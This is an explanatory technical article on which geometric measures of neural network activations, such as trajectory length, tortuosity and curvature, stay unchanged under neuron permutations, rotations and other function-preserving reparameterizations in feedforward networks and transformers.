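# Which geometric measures of neural network activations survive neuron permutations and basis rotations

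## Hidden activations, trajectories and changes of basis

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies the previous layer's numbers by adjustable weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number that a hidden unit produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights to produce good outputs, but it does not assign a meaning to any particular hidden unit. Researchers therefore have to work from the activations to learn how a trained network reaches its answers.

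A layer of 768 units produces 768 activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. Points have distances and angles between them, and a series of points forms a path with a length and bends. Researchers use these geometric quantities to compare networks, tell easy problems from hard ones, and track learning.

The coordinates of hidden activations are partly arbitrary. We can write the same network with its hidden units in a different order, and often in an entirely different coordinate system, without changing its output for any input. If a measurement differs between two such descriptions, it depends at least partly on how we chose to describe the network.

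### Two hidden units with their labels swapped

A small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units shows the problem. Unit A computes x₁ + x₂ and unit B computes x₁ − x₂, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is unit A's output plus three times unit B's.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
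| (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The pair (4, 2) is the activation vector of the first input. The two middle columns form the representation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, uses this layout. Some papers use the transpose, with inputs as columns.

If we list unit B first, the incoming weights move with the units and the output weights swap places, so the output is three times the first unit plus the second. For the input (3, 1) that gives 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, as before, and the other two outputs also stay the same. But the activation vector changes from (4, 2) to (2, 4), and the mean activation of "the first hidden unit" over the three inputs falls from 2.33 to 1.67. The distance between the first two rows of X is √8 in either order.

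Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, states that in a network of any depth, permuting the units of a hidden layer and undoing that permutation in the layer's outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged for every input. Each hidden layer can be permuted independently, and even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

Such a relabelling is the simplest function-preserving change of basis. A change of this kind transforms the hidden coordinates and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate, so every output stays the same. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) calls this freedom a gauge symmetry, a term from physics.

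### Three kinds of trajectory

A trajectory is an ordered series of activation states. Researchers use the term for series across layers, across tokens and across training checkpoints.

For language models, a single table can cover two of these directions, through the layers for a fixed input and along the text at a fixed layer. A transformer, the usual language model architecture, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) arranges the changes in these vectors in a token-by-layer grid.

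In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) study the path that a prompt's activations take through the layers. They average the vectors of all the prompt's tokens at each layer, which gives 13 points in GPT-2 Small, one for the initial embedding and one for each of the 12 layers. The average bend in the path was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (about 41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning and analogy prompts, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 radians for prompts that differed only in wording.

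Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, record the activation vector at one layer for every tenth token as a model writes out its reasoning. Other papers space the points more widely. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, average the last-layer vectors of the tokens in each reasoning step to get one point per step. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses one point per turn of a conversation.

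A trajectory across checkpoints follows a network over training time, where each checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at some stage of training. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) tracks a single layer this way, using the same examples at every checkpoint. Each point on the trajectory is a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly the units vary, separately and together, over all the examples, rather than the activation vector of one input.

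Some trajectories across layers also treat each whole layer as a single point. In *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) describe each layer of an image classifier by its responses to 1,000 test images and treat the layers as successive points on a path. They distinguish the distance between two inputs' activation vectors within a layer from the distance between two layers' representations of all the inputs. Chijiwa's "learning trajectory", by contrast, is a sequence of weights, not activations.

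The shared name has already caused mistakes. Gjølbye and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list Zhou and colleagues among those who follow a single token across layers, although Zhou's trajectories stay at the last layer and move along the reasoning steps. Gjølbye and colleagues also put a 2023 study by Hosseini and Fedorenko in this group, but *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its method from that study, measures bending from token to token inside one layer. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, found that the hidden-state trajectories of a large language model become straighter at the ends of sentences. Such a result holds only for the direction in which the researchers measured it, because token-to-token and layer-to-layer bending describe different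 paths, and a rise in one does not imply any change in the other.

### Length, directness and bending

The same formulas apply to all of these trajectories once we choose how to measure distance. We write the states as h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and the step into state t as vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. Double bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates.

| Measure | Formula | On a straight path |
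|---|---|---|
| Path length | L = ‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ + … + ‖vₙ‖ | equals displacement |
| Displacement | Δ = ‖hₙ − h₀‖ | equals path length |
| Directness | Δ / L | 1 |
| Tortuosity | L / Δ | 1 |
| Turning angle | θₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ) | 0° |
| Menger curvature | cₜ = 2 sin θₜ / ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ₋₁‖ | 0 |

No path between two points is shorter than the straight line, so directness lies between 0 and 1 and tortuosity is never below 1. Tortuosity is undefined when the path ends where it began. Menger curvature is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three successive points, so a tight bend, which fits a small circle, has high curvature.

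A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a length of 3 + 4 = 7 and a displacement of 5, so its directness is 5/7 ≈ 0.71 and its tortuosity is 7/5 = 1.4. The turning angle is 90 degrees. The circle through the three points has a radius of 2.5, so the Menger curvature is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues chose Menger curvature because it depends on distance as well as angle. Doubling every coordinate doubles the path length and halves the Menger curvature, but leaves the turning angle and the directness unchanged. The two measures of bending also differ when a path reverses. A path that goes forward three units and back one has a turning angle of 180 degrees, the maximum, but a Menger curvature of zero, because its three points lie on a line.

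Path length also depends on how densely one samples the path, because leaving out intermediate points can reduce the measured length but never increase it. When Krishnagopal kept only every twentieth checkpoint, the mean tortuosity on the most complex of four tasks fell from 2.05 to 1.71, although the ranking of the four tasks did not change. Absolute values from two papers with different spacing are therefore hard to compare.

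The names of these measures vary more than their formulas. Pandey and colleagues describe path length as accumulated "displacement", a word that elsewhere means the straight-line distance from start to end. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) calls path length "global curvature", and the length-to-chord ratio it uses is the same measure as tortuosity.

Some curvature measures increase as a path gets straighter. The "temporal curvature" in *Geometry of Divergence* is the cosine of the turning angle, so it reaches its maximum of 1 on a perfectly straight path. Lange and colleagues report an "internal angle", measured inside the corner, which is 180 degrees on a straight path, where the turning angle is 0. Readers therefore need the formula to tell whether a reported increase in curvature means that the path bends more or less.

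### Permutations, rotations and invertible linear maps

A linear change of coordinates replaces the representation matrix X with XA, where A is a square matrix. Klabunde and colleagues list the classes of change that researchers commonly consider, three of which are nested.

A permutation relabels the hidden units. Its matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A rotation here is any matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q. This definition includes reflections. Rotations preserve all distances and angles. An invertible linear map is any linear change that can be undone, including stretches and shears, which generally preserve neither distances nor angles. Every permutation is a rotation in this sense, and every rotation is an invertible linear map.

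Applying one example of each to the path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) gives:

| | Original | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) | (2, 1), (0, 1) |
| Second point | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.8, 2.4) | (6, 3) |
| Third point | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (−1.4, 4.8) | (6, 7) |
| Path length | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10.71 |
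| Displacement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9.22 |
| Directness | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Turning angle | 90° | 90° | 90° | 63° |
| Menger curvature | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

A measure is invariant under a class of maps if every map in the class preserves its value, so finding one map that does is not enough to show invariance. For example, the stretch with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) lengthens this path from 7 to 10 but preserves its right angle, only because both steps lie along the axes. Because the classes are nested, a measure that is invariant under all invertible linear maps is also invariant under rotations and permutations, and a measure that fails under permutations also fails under the two larger classes.

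When hidden activations are transformed, the weights applied to them must change to keep the output the same. Cain gives the algebra, writing activation vectors as columns. If the next layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ gives WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. This holds for any invertible matrix D as long as the next step is linear. Nonlinear functions inside the network restrict which matrices can be used, and the restrictions depend on the architecture.

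### Common and separate changes of basis

The table above shows a common change of basis, in which the same matrix acts on all three points. A separate change uses a different map at each layer or checkpoint. The difference between the two is large even for permutations, the mildest class. If we swap the two coordinates at only the middle point of the example path, the path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 3) to (3, 4). Its length drops from 7 to 6.16, its directness rises from 0.71 to 0.81, and its turning angle shrinks from 90 to 72 degrees. These measures subtract one state from the next, which only makes sense if each coordinate stands for the same thing in both.

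Whether the same change of basis applies to every point depends on the trajectory. Along a text at a fixed layer, every point comes from the same units and weights, so any change of basis applies to them all. Across the layers of an ordinary feedforward network, each layer has its own units, which can be relabeled separately. In a transformer, however, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the layers' coordinates can't be changed independently.

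It is less clear whether checkpoints from one training run should share a change of basis. Training starts each update from the existing weights, so the fifth unit at one checkpoint continues the fifth unit at the previous checkpoint, which suggests a shared change. However, one could relabel the units in a single checkpoint without altering its outputs, which suggests separate changes. Krishnagopal relies on the continuity between checkpoints and interprets the results as geometry in the network's own training coordinates. Two networks that started from different random weights have no such continuity, so only separate changes make sense for them.

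Formal definitions of invariance for comparisons between two networks allow each network's activations to be transformed separately. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues call a similarity score s invariant under invertible linear maps only if s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB) for all invertible matrices A and B, which may differ. Klabunde and colleagues also allow a different map for each representation. The plain distance ‖X − Y‖ fails this definition even for rotations, although it is unchanged when the same rotation acts on both matrices. The term "rotation-invariant" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether both matrices must undergo the same rotation.

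The test of a measure then comes down to one sentence: change the coordinates, hold the output fixed, and see whether the number moves.

Cain applied it to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. An invertible linear map, with the compensating change in the weights, left every prediction unchanged but shifted the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs by 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

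Krishnagopal ran the test on trajectories across checkpoints, using ten small networks learning to tell whether a count is odd or even. He applied the same map at every checkpoint, and the output scores changed by less than 10⁻¹⁴. Mean tortuosity was 2.708 and did not change after a permutation or a rotation. Rescaling individual units by factors between 0.5 and 2 raised it to 2.772, with single runs ranging from 1.5 per cent lower to 7.1 per cent higher. These shifts show that this tortuosity is not invariant under invertible linear maps in general, but they don't bound the effect of more extreme rescaling.

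## Which changes of basis leave a network's output unchanged

Before testing a geometric measure, we need to find which changes of basis the network's architecture permits. A change is permitted if, for every possible input, the layer's incoming weights can produce the new coordinates and its outgoing weights can undo the change before the next computation.

Activation vectors are columns in this section, so a layer computes Wx + b. A change of basis replaces an activation vector h with Ah and the representation matrix X with XAᵀ.

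### Linear layers

The simplest case is a network of two linear layers, y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that any invertible matrix A can change the basis of the hidden layer without changing the output. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and b₁ with Ab₁ changes the hidden vector from h to Ah, and replacing W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ cancels that change.

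Cain used only the second half of this argument, transforming the last hidden vector directly and compensating in the classifier's weights. In a small convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, this changed the output scores by about 10⁻⁵, which is rounding error. A linear readout can undo any invertible linear map, but if the hidden layer ends in a nonlinear function, changing its incoming weights will not generally produce the transformed vector, so the network needs an additional linear layer to compute it.

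### ReLU, tanh and GELU

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function σ to each unit separately. A change of basis applied to the incoming weights therefore passes through σ before the outgoing weights can undo it. According to Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, an invertible matrix A is permitted if some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z. Multiplying the incoming weights and biases on the left by A then multiplies the activations by B, and multiplying the outgoing weights on the right by B⁻¹ leaves the network's output unchanged.

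This condition rules out mixing units. Suppose that row i of A has non-zero entries for two units, j and k. Differentiating both sides with respect to zⱼ gives

σ′((Az)ᵢ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(zⱼ).

If we hold zⱼ fixed and vary zₖ, the right side stays constant, but the left side varies unless σ has the same slope everywhere. If σ is nonlinear, each row of A can therefore have only one non-zero entry. Because A is invertible, these entries fall in different columns, so A is a permutation combined with a separate multiplier for each unit.

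The permitted multipliers depend on the activation function σ. A multiplier λ is permitted if some constant μ satisfies σ(λz) = μσ(z) for all z.

ReLU, the function in the earlier two-unit example, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying its input by any positive λ multiplies its output by λ, so μ = λ works. A negative λ fails because at z = −1 the input λz is positive, so ReLU outputs a positive number, while μ times the original output is zero.

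Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a unit's activation can change sign without affecting the network's output if its outgoing weights change sign too. Sign changes are the only rescalings that work, because tanh levels off at 1 and −1 however we scale its input. So if tanh(λz) = μ tanh(z) for all z, with λ nonzero, then μ must be 1 or −1, and λ must equal μ. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "signed permutations" for permutations combined with these sign changes.

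GELU, which many transformers use, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its graph resembles ReLU's, but doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.32, while doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies it by 0.29. Godfrey and colleagues prove that no input multiplier except 1 scales all outputs equally, so a GELU layer permits only permutations. They also estimate how far GELU departs from ReLU's scaling rule. For standard normal inputs and large λ, the root-mean-square gap between GELU(λz) and λ·GELU(z) is about 0.127λ.

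Gated layers allow more changes of basis. They multiply σ(W₁x), unit by unit, by a second linear map W₂x. Scaling one entry of W₂x by any non-zero factor scales the matching entry of the product by the same factor, whatever σ is, and dividing that unit's outgoing weights by the factor cancels the change. The product therefore permits permutations and non-zero per-unit scalings, even if σ is GELU.

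In the two-unit ReLU network from the previous section, the hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is the first activation plus three times the second. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. For the input (3, 1), the activations change from (4, 2) to (8, 2), but the output is still 0.5 × 8 + 3 × 2 = 10. The distance between the activation vectors of (3, 1) and (1, 1) rises from 2.83 to 4.47.

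Now suppose we rotate the two units' inputs by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For the network input (3, 1), the vector (4, 2) becomes (−2, 4), and ReLU changes it to (0, 4). For the network input (2, 2), the vector (4, 0) also becomes (0, 4). The original outputs were 10 and 4, and no outgoing weights can produce two different outputs from the same hidden vector.

Godfrey and colleagues ran a looser version of this check on small convolutional ReLU networks with about 87 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The networks lost significantly less accuracy after a random permutation with positive scalings than after a random rotation.

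With batch normalisation, common in image networks, a unit's incoming weights can also be multiplied by any positive constant without changing the network's output. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values over a batch of inputs, which removes the rescaling, so the outgoing weights need no adjustment. The rescaling can change measures of the activations before normalisation, but not after it.

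### Feedforward layers change separately, but skip connections tie them together

In a plain feedforward network, each weight matrix sits between two hidden layers and can absorb a change in both. Chijiwa gives the formula for permutations, and it holds for any permitted map that passes through σ unchanged, as those for ReLU, tanh and GELU do:

Wᵢ → AᵢWᵢAᵢ₋₁⁻¹, bᵢ → Aᵢbᵢ.

The left factor puts layer i into its new coordinates, and the right factor undoes the change in layer i − 1. Aᵢ and Aᵢ₋₁ are independent, so each hidden layer can have its own permutation. The network's inputs and outputs keep their coordinates, because reordering them would change the function.

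A skip connection removes this independence by adding a block's input to its output, so hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + g(hᵢ₋₁). If we multiply the input by a matrix Aᵢ₋₁ and the block's output by Aᵢ, the sum becomes Aᵢ₋₁hᵢ₋₁ + Aᵢg(hᵢ₋₁). Godfrey and colleagues show that this equals a fixed matrix times the original sum only if the two matrices are equal. For example, if the block's input is (4, 2) and its output is (1, 0), their sum is (5, 2). Swapping only the input's coordinates gives (2, 4) + (1, 0) = (3, 4), which is not a reordering of (5, 2).

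The same argument applies at every block, so the whole chain must share one change of basis. Units inside a block can have their own change of basis if no skip connection touches them. *GradMetaNet* (2025) treats transformers this way, using one permutation for all weight matrices that read from or write to the residual stream.

### Transformers with RMSNorm permit any rotation of the residual stream

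No pointwise function acts directly on the residual stream of a standard transformer. Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result back:

x → x + W_out σ(W_in · norm(x) + b_in) + b_out.

Here σ stands for all the nonlinear computation inside the block, whether attention or a hidden layer. Which changes of basis in the residual stream leave the output unchanged therefore depends on the normalisation.

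RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. This multiplication depends on the coordinate axes, but the next operation is linear, so we can absorb the gains into W_in and set them all to 1. RMSNorm then only divides x by a multiple of its length. A rotation Q preserves length, so norm(Qx) = Q·norm(x). Zhao and colleagues describe the general case, in which any function that only rescales a vector according to its length commutes with rotations.

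Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this property to prove that one rotation can pass through an entire transformer. Since the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, the changes to the weights are:

| Weights | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Embedding matrix E | QE |
| Input weights of every block (gains included) | W_in Qᵀ |
| Output weights and output bias of every block | QW_out, Qb_out |
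| Final readout (last gains included) | W_head Qᵀ |
| Input biases and readout bias | unchanged |

The embedding starts the stream in the rotated coordinates. Normalisation preserves the rotation, Qᵀ cancels it before the nonlinear computation, and Q rotates the block's result so that it matches the stream it is added to. The readout finally cancels the rotation. Anything else added to the stream must be rotated too. For vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, *GLF-Q* (2026) lists the patch embedding, the position vectors and the class token as the parts to rotate.

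Stretches and shears don't leave the output unchanged because of the normalisation step, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out. For example, doubling the first coordinate lengthens (3, 4) from 5 to 7.21 but leaves the length of (0, 1) unchanged. Normalisation then divides these inputs by different extra factors, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can correct for all of them. Uniform rescaling is an exception. If we multiply the embedding and all output weights and biases by the same positive number, every normalisation cancels it exactly, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

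### LayerNorm permits slightly fewer rotations

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before rescaling the vector. This subtraction, called centring, removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, so rotating a vector before centring it can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. For example, centring (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and rotating that by 90 degrees gives (1, 1). Rotating (3, 1) first gives (−1, 3), and centring that gives (−2, 2).

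Let u be the vector whose coordinates are all 1. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, limits the class for LayerNorm to rotations Q with Qu = u. Rotations that reverse u also work, because centring removes the component along u regardless of its sign. Every permutation fixes u, so all permutations are still allowed. In a wide network, the restriction removes only a small share of the free parameters. At a width of 768, rotations have 294,528 free parameters, and the rotations that fix u have 293,761.

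Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the restriction by converting the network. Every block and the final readout subtract the mean when they read the stream, so one can build the subtraction into the embedding and output weights instead and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The outputs stay the same, and the converted network permits any rotation. However, the conversion is not a change of basis, because it deletes the mean component of every activation vector in the stream, and no invertible map does that. A measure can therefore pass the test under all rotations and still change at the conversion step.

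### Engineers already use the rotations to compress models

Several compression methods depend on rotating the residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate it so that its coordinates line up with its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They then delete the coordinates that vary least, together with the matching rows and columns of the weights. With 25 per cent of the coordinates deleted, the language model Llama-2 70B kept 96 per cent of its average score on downstream tasks without further training. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.32 to 4.60. The deletion causes this loss, since the rotation alone leaves the network's output unchanged in exact arithmetic.

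*QuaRot* (2024) keeps all the coordinates and uses a rotation to store numbers in four bits. Rounding this coarse works badly if a few coordinates hold very large values, and a rotation can spread those values over many coordinates. The method absorbs the gains, then merges the rotation into the weights on each side of a block. Karasan notes that SpinQuant learns its rotations instead of fixing them in advance. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same property.

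These methods show that full-sized trained models have this freedom, and that activations can look very different after a rotation. The rotation in *QuaRot* could greatly change a measure based on the largest coordinate of an activation vector, although the full-precision model would still give the same output.

### Attention heads have their own coordinates

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from each token's activation x. For each token, the head averages the values, and the dot product of that token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the other token's value gets. The head then multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

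The dot products depend on the query and key weights only through the product W_QᵀW_K. We can replace W_Q with UW_Q and W_K with (Uᵀ)⁻¹W_K for any invertible U, and the two changes cancel. Likewise, we can replace W_V with VW_V and W_O with W_O V⁻¹ for any invertible V, which need not equal U. U and V can differ between heads, and we can reorder the heads because the layer sums their outputs.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states that no other changes leave the output of a whole attention layer unchanged, provided that the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K. These conditions fail only for a negligible set of weights. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) also describes this class of changes as maximal.

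The result changes if the model uses rotary position encoding, now the usual method in language models. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. These rotations come between W_Qᵀ and W_K in the product, so U has to commute with all of them. Tran and colleagues show that U can then only rotate and rescale within each pair. The key rotates by the same angle as the query and scales by the reciprocal factor. In a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the free parameters in U from 16,384 to 128. The allowed changes of basis for the values stay the same. Sinusoidal encoding, an older method that adds position vectors to the input, restricts neither the queries and keys nor the values.

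Heads also limit which permutations preserve a layer's function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) analyzes a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to order the eight coordinates, only 1,152 keep each head's coordinates together. The other 39,168 mix coordinates from both heads, which changes the layer's function for at least some weights. A permutation test on concatenated head activations therefore has to keep each head's coordinates together.

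Some work considers only the rotations among these maps. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) points out that rotations preserve both the network's output and the dynamics of gradient descent with momentum.

Changes of basis inside a head don't affect the residual stream, and they can be combined with a rotation of the stream. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates the stream by U and a block's queries and keys by a different rotation O, so that W_Q becomes OW_QUᵀ. Both changes preserve lengths and angles in the stream. Lengths and angles among queries alone can change, because invertible maps inside the head can stretch the queries.

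### Some changes need an extra linear map

All the changes to transformers above can be written into the weights of the same architecture once the gains are absorbed. Other changes of basis also leave the output unchanged but require an additional operation.

Ashkboos and colleagues found that the principal components differed from block to block, so they wanted a separate rotation Qᵢ for each block. An unmodified skip connection does not allow this. They therefore inserted the matrix QᵢQᵢ₋₁ᵀ into the skip connection to convert the old stream to the new block's coordinates. No existing weight matrix can absorb this correction, so the model has to perform an extra multiplication at every block.

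A rescaling that varies with depth raises the same issue in a simpler form. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, considers a transformer whose blocks normalise their inputs, with oᵢ for the stream after block i:

oᵢ = oᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(norm(oᵢ₋₁)).

For any positive numbers aᵢ, there is a network with the same outputs whose stream is aᵢoᵢ. We scale the embedding by its own factor, multiply the output weights of block i by aᵢ₋₁, and then multiply the whole sum, skip connection included, by aᵢ/aᵢ₋₁:

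(aᵢ/aᵢ₋₁) · [aᵢ₋₁oᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ₋₁Fᵢ(norm(oᵢ₋₁))] = aᵢoᵢ.

The next block normalises its input, which removes the factor aᵢ as long as aᵢ scales the skip connection as well as the block's output. Suppose the stream is (3, 0), the block adds (0, 4), and we want to double the stream from this point on. Doubling the sum gives (6, 8), which has the same direction as (3, 4). Doubling only the block's output gives (3, 8), which has a different direction, so the next block would compute something different.

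Mazaheri tested this on the language model Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. The largest change in any output score was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The test also measured a matrix for each layer, containing the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at that layer. The mean diagonal entry of this matrix doubled at layer 19 and did not change at layer 20, as expected from the algebra. The test needed 32-bit numbers because rounding alone caused a drift of about 3 per cent in a 16-bit format.

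An ordinary skip connection has no adjustable multiplier, and Mazaheri says that the rescaled network is not the same architecture. If all the aᵢ are equal, the ratios are 1 and the rescaling is uniform, which needs no extra part. *Gathered, Not Admitted* uses the depth-varying version to rule out measures that depend on the scale of the derivative matrices. This only requires the function to stay the same.

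This standard is much harsher for a measure that compares successive layers, such as path length, because the rescaling would stretch the steps of the path unevenly. If inserted maps count, there is also no reason to allow only scalars. We could apply a different invertible map to the stream after every block and insert corrections where the blocks read the stream and in the skip connections. That would let us move the layers' activations almost anywhere relative to one another. Anyone reporting a test result should therefore state whether the changes stayed within the architecture.

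Adding width also changes the architecture, but more mildly. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that the map on the residual stream can be a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns, which places the activations in a wider stream. This map preserves all distances and angles but increases the number of coordinates.

The table lists the changes that fit within each architecture and leave the output unchanged for all inputs and all weights. A particular network can allow other changes too. For instance, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every possible input, changing its outgoing weights does not affect the output.

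| Architecture and location | Permitted class | Where the inverse goes | Common or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear hidden layer | any invertible map | next layer's weights | separate for each layer |
| ReLU hidden layer | permutations and positive per-unit scalings | next layer's weights | separate for each layer |
| tanh hidden layer | permutations and sign flips | next layer's weights | separate for each layer |
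| GELU hidden layer | permutations | next layer's weights | separate for each layer |
| ReLU network with skip connections, at the ends of blocks | permutations and positive per-unit scalings | weights that read the stream | common to all connected layers |
| Transformer with RMSNorm, residual stream | any rotation once the gains are absorbed, and one uniform rescaling | input weights of every block, and the readout | common to all layers |
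| Transformer with LayerNorm, residual stream | rotations that fix or reverse the all-ones vector, and one uniform rescaling | input weights of every block, and the readout | common to all layers |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | any invertible map | key weights (inverse transpose) | separate for each head |
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | a turn and a rescaling of each coordinate pair | key weights (inverse transpose) | separate for each head |
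| Values | any invertible map | head's output weights | separate for each head |

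## How much invariance to demand of a measure

A network's architecture determines which changes of basis leave its output unchanged, but not which changes should leave a geometric measure unchanged. The more changes a measure is invariant to, the more differences between networks it hides. In the extreme case, a measure that equals 7 for every network is invariant under any map but cannot distinguish between networks. Researchers have argued for invariance under all invertible linear maps, under rotations only, and under permutations only.

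### All invertible linear maps

The case for the largest class is that the linear step after a hidden layer can undo any invertible matrix D. Cain therefore treats h and Dh as two descriptions of the same representation, since both give the next layer the same information. Distances and angles then depend on which description we use. The inner product of Du and Dv is uᵀDᵀDv, so changing coordinates has the same effect as keeping the original vectors and replacing their inner product with uᵀGv, where G = DᵀD. If D is a rotation, G is the identity matrix, so distances and angles stay the same.

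Cain recommends either using invariant quantities or stating a convention that fixes the coordinates. Whitening is one such convention, which rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction. If two representations differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ by at most a rotation. A rotation-invariant measure computed after whitening is therefore invariant under all invertible linear maps.

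Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this kind of argument about network weights in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They examined the conjecture that networks do better on new data if training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. They proved that the rescaling ReLU permits, which multiplies one layer's weights by a positive number α and divides the next layer's by α, can make the largest curvature at any minimum arbitrarily large, unless all the second derivatives there are zero.

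Two networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness, measured as the largest curvature of the error at a minimum. Suppose a network with one hidden unit outputs b·ReLU(ax) and is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1. For positive a and b, the error is ½(ab − 1)². Every positive pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, where the largest curvature is a² + b². This is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, and sharpness measured this way can't explain how well a network generalises.

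Dinh and colleagues also found the opposite fault in a definition of flatness based on the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the error stays nearly constant. For the networks they studied, this volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero weights, so the rescaling does not change it, but it cannot rank these minima.

A measure that fails can sometimes be repaired. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the one-unit example, the second derivative with respect to a is b², so the product is a²b², which equals 1 at both minima. This precedent involves only rescalings that a ReLU network permits, so it supports testing measures against function-preserving changes but gives no reason to include every invertible linear map.

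Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a more direct reason. They compare two models that may have been trained separately, whereas Cain compares two descriptions of one model. In each model, the probability of an answer y to an input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the M-dimensional activation vector just before the readout and g(y) is a vector assigned to the answer y. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

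Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another cancels the normalising sum, and taking logarithms gives

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x).

Each pair of answers gives one such equation. If M pairs have linearly independent differences in both models, we can solve the equations to get f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. Models with identical predictions therefore have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map, but the theorem does not guarantee that the map is a rotation. A measure that changes under such maps can differ between two models that behave identically.

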